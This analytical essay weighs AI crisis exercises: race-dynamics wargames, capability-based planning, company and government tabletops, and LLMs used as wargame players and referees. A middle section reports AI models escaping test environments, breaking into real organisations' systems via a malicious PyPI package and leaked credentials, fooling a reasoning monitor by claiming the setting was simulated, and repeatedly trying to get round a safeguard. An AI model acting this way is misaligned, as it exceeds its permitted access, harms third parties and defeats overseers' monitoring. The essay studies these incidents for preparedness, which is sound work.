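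*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve recurring patterns, drawn from three facilitators' experience of 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In the games, companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the side behind in the race attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In a few, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team broke the agreement. The facilitators explicitly gave the deploying team the option to wait in almost every game. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players worked on AI or were training to.

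The rules partly produced some of these patterns. The designers had companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it is not very surprising that governments usually lagged behind. The players' refusal to wait is more informative because they had a real choice, though they were also trying to meet victory conditions.

The 43 games do not yield probabilities the way Clark's synthetic storms do, because her storms started from measurements of real ones. Nobody has measured how often governments attack a rival that is about to deploy a transformative AI, so a pattern's appearance in half the games does not mean it has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in the world. The games can still show how a race might lead to war, which a planner may find useful without a probability.

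### Thirteen capabilities out of 65

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues' pilot study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), used scenarios without any players. They object to planning that ranks threats by likelihood and impact, because experts disagree so widely about the future of AI. The British government's risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. The researchers propose asking what a government would need to be able to do across many possible crises, without deciding which is most likely.

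The choice of scenarios can bias the resulting list of capabilities. Of the 15 scenarios that the Department of Homeland Security used in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed its list. Mengesha and colleagues therefore vary three yes-or-no features within each of four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. Three features give eight combinations, so four classes should give 32 scenarios. Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 28, and this is the number that fits its published results.

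A capability is something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each scenario, raters decide whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could take its place. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply whatever rule it prefers to these ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective and its side effects are not severe. Under a stricter rule, it counts only those in which the capability would change the course of the crisis.

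The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and treats the results as an illustration. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Coordination was therefore useful almost everywhere, but it was rarely enough to end a crisis. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, against 32 per cent for containing deployment.

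Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities and offered no substitute for any of them. Strope's dry dock likewise depended on a power plant that had no substitute. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 12 essential capabilities to work, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 28 per cent chance of getting all 12. Biological scenarios had few essential capabilities, and existing institutions could handle more of the work.

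This method is closer to the civil defence manual than the RAND exercises are, because it starts with a list and records how much worse the response is when an item is missing. But the list covers what a government may need to do, not what any actual government can do. The method also leaves out probabilities, but it weights every scenario equally and has eight in each of its four classes, so each class counts for a quarter of the total, as though all four were equally likely. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting.

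### Which systems fail

AI companies hold exercises too. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms are privately planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely one is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it "conducts preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi says the planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. The companies therefore seem to include their own freedom to operate in their inventory of what is vulnerable.

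| Exercise | Event model | Inventory | Vulnerability measure | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Fixed story in two turns | The United States as players know it | Players' judgement | Power, water and robots, then control of the AI |
| European exercises | Fixed story in two turns | Infrastructure and government systems, without a baseline survey | Players' judgement | Cybersecurity, then leverage over the model's supplier |
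| Economic disruption games | Rapid disruption by AGI | Workers, businesses and safety nets | Players' judgement | Jobs and public support |
| Intelligence Rising | A race shaped by players' moves | Scores for each team and for global stability | Rules, facilitator's rulings and dice | Cooperation between rivals, and often control of the AI |
| Capability-based pilot | Written scenarios in four classes | 65 government capabilities | Ratings of what the response cannot do without | Varies by class |
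| Company exercises | Probably a major cyberattack | Essential services and the companies' own position | Not public | Finance, internet, power or water, then public tolerance |

Vital systems security applies with little change when AI threatens power, finance or water. Backups and spare capacity help whether the cause is AI, a bombing or a storm, and RAND's players asked for both. Loss of control is harder to fit into this framework. A bomb or a hurricane does its damage and is over, so planners can estimate the damage and then organise repairs. Rogue agents would still be active during the repairs and might be inside the telephone network that officials were using to coordinate the work. Restoring the electricity would not end the crisis, because someone would still have to regain control of the agents.

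AI can also be one of the systems that need protection. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has practised with industry for the compromise of a critical AI system. According to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, CISA has held two exercises on AI security incidents and is using the lessons for a playbook on how government and companies should work together. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, some players wanted to develop AI quickly to defend against AI-enabled attacks. A government that did so would depend on some AI systems to regain control of others, and would need to know that its own were still under control.

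## What an exercise can and cannot establish

The case for AI crisis exercises comes down to four premises:

1. No record of AI catastrophes exists from which to estimate the next one.
2. People who act out a crisis discover things that a record could not show them.
3. What they discover is a weakness in the response, which is worth knowing however likely the crisis is.
4. Somebody then repairs the weakness.

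All four need qualifying, and the last is the least secure.

### Incidents without a frequency

The premise about records looked stronger before the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

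In all four, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

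It is hard to calculate a rate from real incidents because nobody has settled on a unit to count them against, such as the cars and years a motor insurer uses. Anthropic found the first three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many kinds of training and testing that had nothing to do with hacking. Neither search was a sample of ordinary use.

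Even an agreed rate would soon go out of date, because the models keep changing. Anthropic ran a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent. Anthropic warns against taking these percentages at face value, because the simulation software was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

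Extrapolating from such incidents to far larger events is harder still. A hurricane modeller can work from ordinary storms to extreme ones because both obey the same physics. No comparable relationship connects an AI model that enters one database with the agents that take over factories in RAND's Robot Insurgency. Anthropic found that each incident involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task, without coordinating with other copies or trying to hide. A quiet period would not show that the risk was low, just as 30 years without a storm did not show this for the coastal town. Even if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were 26 per cent, about one decade in twenty would pass without one.

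The incidents are more useful for designing exercises. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about half. Designers who want officials to receive a false all-clear in an exercise can now base it on a real case. The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that AI failures are on record but cannot show how often catastrophes happen.

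### Scripts and surprises

Claudia Aradau, a scholar of international politics, doubts that people discover much by acting out a disaster. Her article *The myth of preparedness* examines British exercises such as Project Argus, which trained the staff of shops, hotels and other businesses to deal with a terrorist attack. Security advisers first told participants that the next attack was "a question of when, not if", then played a film in which a bomb went off. Participants had five minutes to communicate with those around them, fifteen to take control and forty to reassure people, and they were expected to be working with the emergency services within two hours. Nobody discussed why the attack had happened. Aradau compares this to a ritual, in which people perform the right gestures and so feel that they have mastered an event already declared inevitable.

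Some AI exercises are open to the same objection. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that in the simplest professional games, players' decisions serve only for discussion and the outcome is generally predetermined. Robot Insurgency is close to this kind of game because both of its turns were written beforehand. Its story also leaves out the question of whether anyone should have built such agents. But RAND did not script the players' response, and they argued over questions such as whether civilians should destroy machines.

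Samimian-Darash's fieldwork in Israel answers Aradau more fully. *Practicing Uncertainty* (2016) draws on fifteen months of observing preparations for Turning Point, an annual national exercise that involves every ministry, local authorities and the public. Israel began it after the 2006 war in Lebanon, when about four thousand rockets exposed how poorly the country had prepared its civilians. An official told her that the scenario was "not a prophecy, it's a decision". The organisers start with intelligence about threats, but they do not replay a past war or try to predict the next one. They also avoid the worst case, and one of them criticised Dark Winter for simply choosing the extreme.

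For the 2015 exercise, the organisers wrote 24,000 incidents in advance. They used a spreadsheet to set the number of injured in each region, so that hospitals would cope in some places and not in others. The script still changed once people began to act on it. On the second day, two northern municipalities evacuated their towns as a precaution, so the organisers had to aim the next day's imaginary rockets at other cities. Participants also treated almost everything that was not a rocket as a cyberattack, which hid the planted cyberattacks.

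Those false alarms are a good reply to Aradau, because nobody wrote them into the script and a real attack might well cause the same confusion. Other surprises are harder to interpret. By that evening, participants had dealt with only one of the 55 simulated blackouts since the morning. The authorities may really have been bad at restoring power, or participants may have found it hard to take an imaginary blackout seriously while their own lights were on.

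Samimian-Darash argues that an exercise meant to prepare people for an uncertain future can instead keep them in a permanent state of emergency. Over the years the scenarios grew from dozens of missiles to hundreds and then thousands, more ministries set up emergency departments, and each exercise led to another. In *Reimagining crisis management*, a thesis on Finnish public authorities, Räisänen (2024) distinguishes exercises that make a response routine from those that let people explore uncertainty. She argues that the authorities' current way of imagining threats contributes to an "illusion of control".

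Drilling a known response is useful when people need to follow a checklist rather than improvise, as a hotel manager does when there is a bomb in the lobby, but it does not uncover unknown problems. Participants need enough freedom to force the organisers to change their plans, as the two Israeli municipalities did, if an exercise is to uncover such problems. Players have that freedom in Intelligence Rising but have hardly any in Robot Insurgency.

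### Outcomes that look like forecasts

King's College London's press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (February 2026) described an experiment in which three language models played a war game. The researchers started each crisis themselves, as the organisers of any exercise do, so the 95 per cent figure cannot include the chance that a crisis begins. Readers could also easily mistake it for an estimate of how often a real crisis would lead to nuclear threats.

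If a certain kind of AI crisis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any year, and the government's response would fail 60 per cent of the time, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.06 per cent. If the crisis had a 1 in 10 chance of starting, the chance of a catastrophe would be 6 per cent with the same response. An exercise could at best help estimate the 60 per cent failure rate, and a handful of runs gives little information even about that. All four Robot Insurgency groups were at a loss over how to strike back, but this would happen about one time in twenty even if only 47 per cent of all possible groups would get stuck in this way.

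Officials can confirm some weaknesses without statistics, such as the missing list of systems to shut down in the same game. An official can make a few telephone calls the next morning to find out whether the government has such a list. Exercises are most reliable for findings of this kind, because the game only raises the question and officials can answer it with evidence from outside the game. A finding about how leaders would behave under pressure is much harder to check this way.

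#### The choice of scenario

Whoever chooses an exercise's scenario largely decides which weaknesses it can reveal. Of the 15 American planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism, so a capability that worked only against terrorists could have been useful in 12 scenarios, while one that worked only in other disasters could have been useful in at most 3. Ranking capabilities by the number of scenarios in which they were useful would have reflected the mix of scenarios on the list, regardless of the real dangers.

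Britain made the mistake of preparing for a particular disease. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Suppose each patient infects three others, and officials isolate everybody as soon as symptoms appear. This stops the outbreak if people pass on the disease only once they have symptoms. But if half of all infections come from people without symptoms, each patient still infects 1.5 others on average, and the outbreak keeps growing even though officials carry out the plan perfectly.

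AI companies can make the same mistake in their own tests. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps are likely to remain.

#### Language models as players and referees

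Language models make it easy to play a scenario hundreds of times, and some institutions already use them in games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a CIA project in which people play open-ended wargames alongside or against simulated characters. War Room (2026) reports that a few seminars at the US Army War College used models to speed up refereeing.

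More runs give a more precise estimate, but only for the model and scenario tested, which may not be the ones that matter. If a model threatens a nuclear strike in 950 of 1,000 runs, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the paper behind the King's College study, describes an earlier experiment in which models played a US-China crisis far more aggressively than human experts did and were highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. It also cites a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, in which Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when that was disastrous. A crisis might therefore unfold differently if a government replaced one company's model with another's.

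Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, respond to alarming headlines about experiments in which language models play wargames. They argue that these experiments provide data on language models. Even those data are hard to explain. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation, which could be the model's training, its instructions, the scenario or the rules.

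Using a model as referee adds another difficulty. Riedl and Matlin (2026), in *Position*, point out that in an open-ended game the model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Suppose a player sends a ship to follow an enemy vessel and the referee rules that the two collide. The crisis has escalated although neither side chose to escalate it, and a report of the game may not make clear why. They argue that nobody should use such games to inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, an evidence-based argument for safety that outsiders can check. For now, they would use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions.

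In exercises for AI crises, where one of the parties may be an AI, it seems right for people to play the people and a model to play the AI. A model is a poor substitute for the president, but it may be the best available player for the part of a model. Even then, it may not act as it would outside the exercise. In every simulated run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had reasoned that the situation was in some way fake, for instance that the people it met were bots, and Anthropic points out that this conclusion is correct in a simulation.

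### Who repairs the weakness

An exercise changes nothing unless someone acts on the after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and what should change. Sometimes people do. In 1983 an American wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits it with contributing to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. That lesson required leaders to abandon a belief, whereas most lessons about preparedness require them to buy something, train people or settle a dispute between departments, and then keep paying for the preparations through years without a crisis.

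Exercise Cygnus shows two ways this can go wrong. In October 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for one. COVID-19 arrived less than four years later. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the failure to learn enough from past exercises and the focus on influenza. Officials had found real weaknesses through Cygnus, but the government did not repair enough of them. Even full repair would have left Britain better prepared for influenza than for COVID-19.

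Lakoff remarked that preparedness succeeds even when it fails, which helps explain why such disappointments do not discredit exercises. He also told Nucho that people working within preparedness find it hard to ask about causes of failure outside it, such as inequality, political polarisation or distrust of experts. An exercise may also draw attention away from routine upkeep. Lakoff distinguishes preparing for a disruption from maintaining what already exists, and Nucho notes that American civil engineers had recently given the country's infrastructure a C–.

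The number of exercises held is a poor measure of readiness. A better one would be the share of recommendations carried out, with a named body responsible for each. Running the same scenario again would not be enough to show readiness, since participants may have learned the answer. Britain has taken a step towards independent checking. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, as Mengesha and colleagues report, included a "red team" for the first time to challenge the results.

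An extra obstacle for AI exercises is that the people who discover a gap often cannot close it. Anthropic could change its own tests within weeks, but the back channel to China and the shutdown powers that RAND's players wanted would require the agreement of a rival government and many companies.

### Where the comparison with storms breaks down

New storms keep testing catastrophe models, as those of 2004 and 2005 did, but most AI scenarios have had no such test. A designer can compare a fictional break-in with the incidents of 2026, but no real event yet corresponds to rogue agents seizing factories or a government racing to deploy a transformative AI. Until one does, two designers with opposite assumptions can keep running their scenarios without learning whose assumptions are wrong.

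Unlike a storm, an AI threat can also adapt to the plan. A person who uses AI for an attack may look for gaps in the defences, especially if the government has published its list of critical systems, and an AI system might do so without being told to. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a safeguard that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried similar actions to get round the block. Its changes were simple, and the safeguard kept stopping them. A more capable model might find a way through, so a safeguard that works in an exercise may not work against later models.

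The most basic difference is that an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ends humanity's prospects, might leave no time to respond, or nobody to do so. Preparing for the consequences makes little sense if nobody survives them. Anderson and Adey (2011), in *Affect and security*, observed British emergency exercises and found that they are set in an interval between a threatening event and the disaster it could become, which officials use to send ambulances, restore power and reassure the public. Robot Insurgency also has such an interval, since most of the country still works when the committee first meets.

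Exercises could still help people prepare for the period before such an event, when they can prevent it. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives a rough idea of what prevention would involve. They compared the capabilities needed in existential scenarios with those needed in less extreme global catastrophes. The only capabilities unique to the existential scenarios were ways of containing AI's computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. A government would need all of these working before the crisis, because it could not count on a second attempt.
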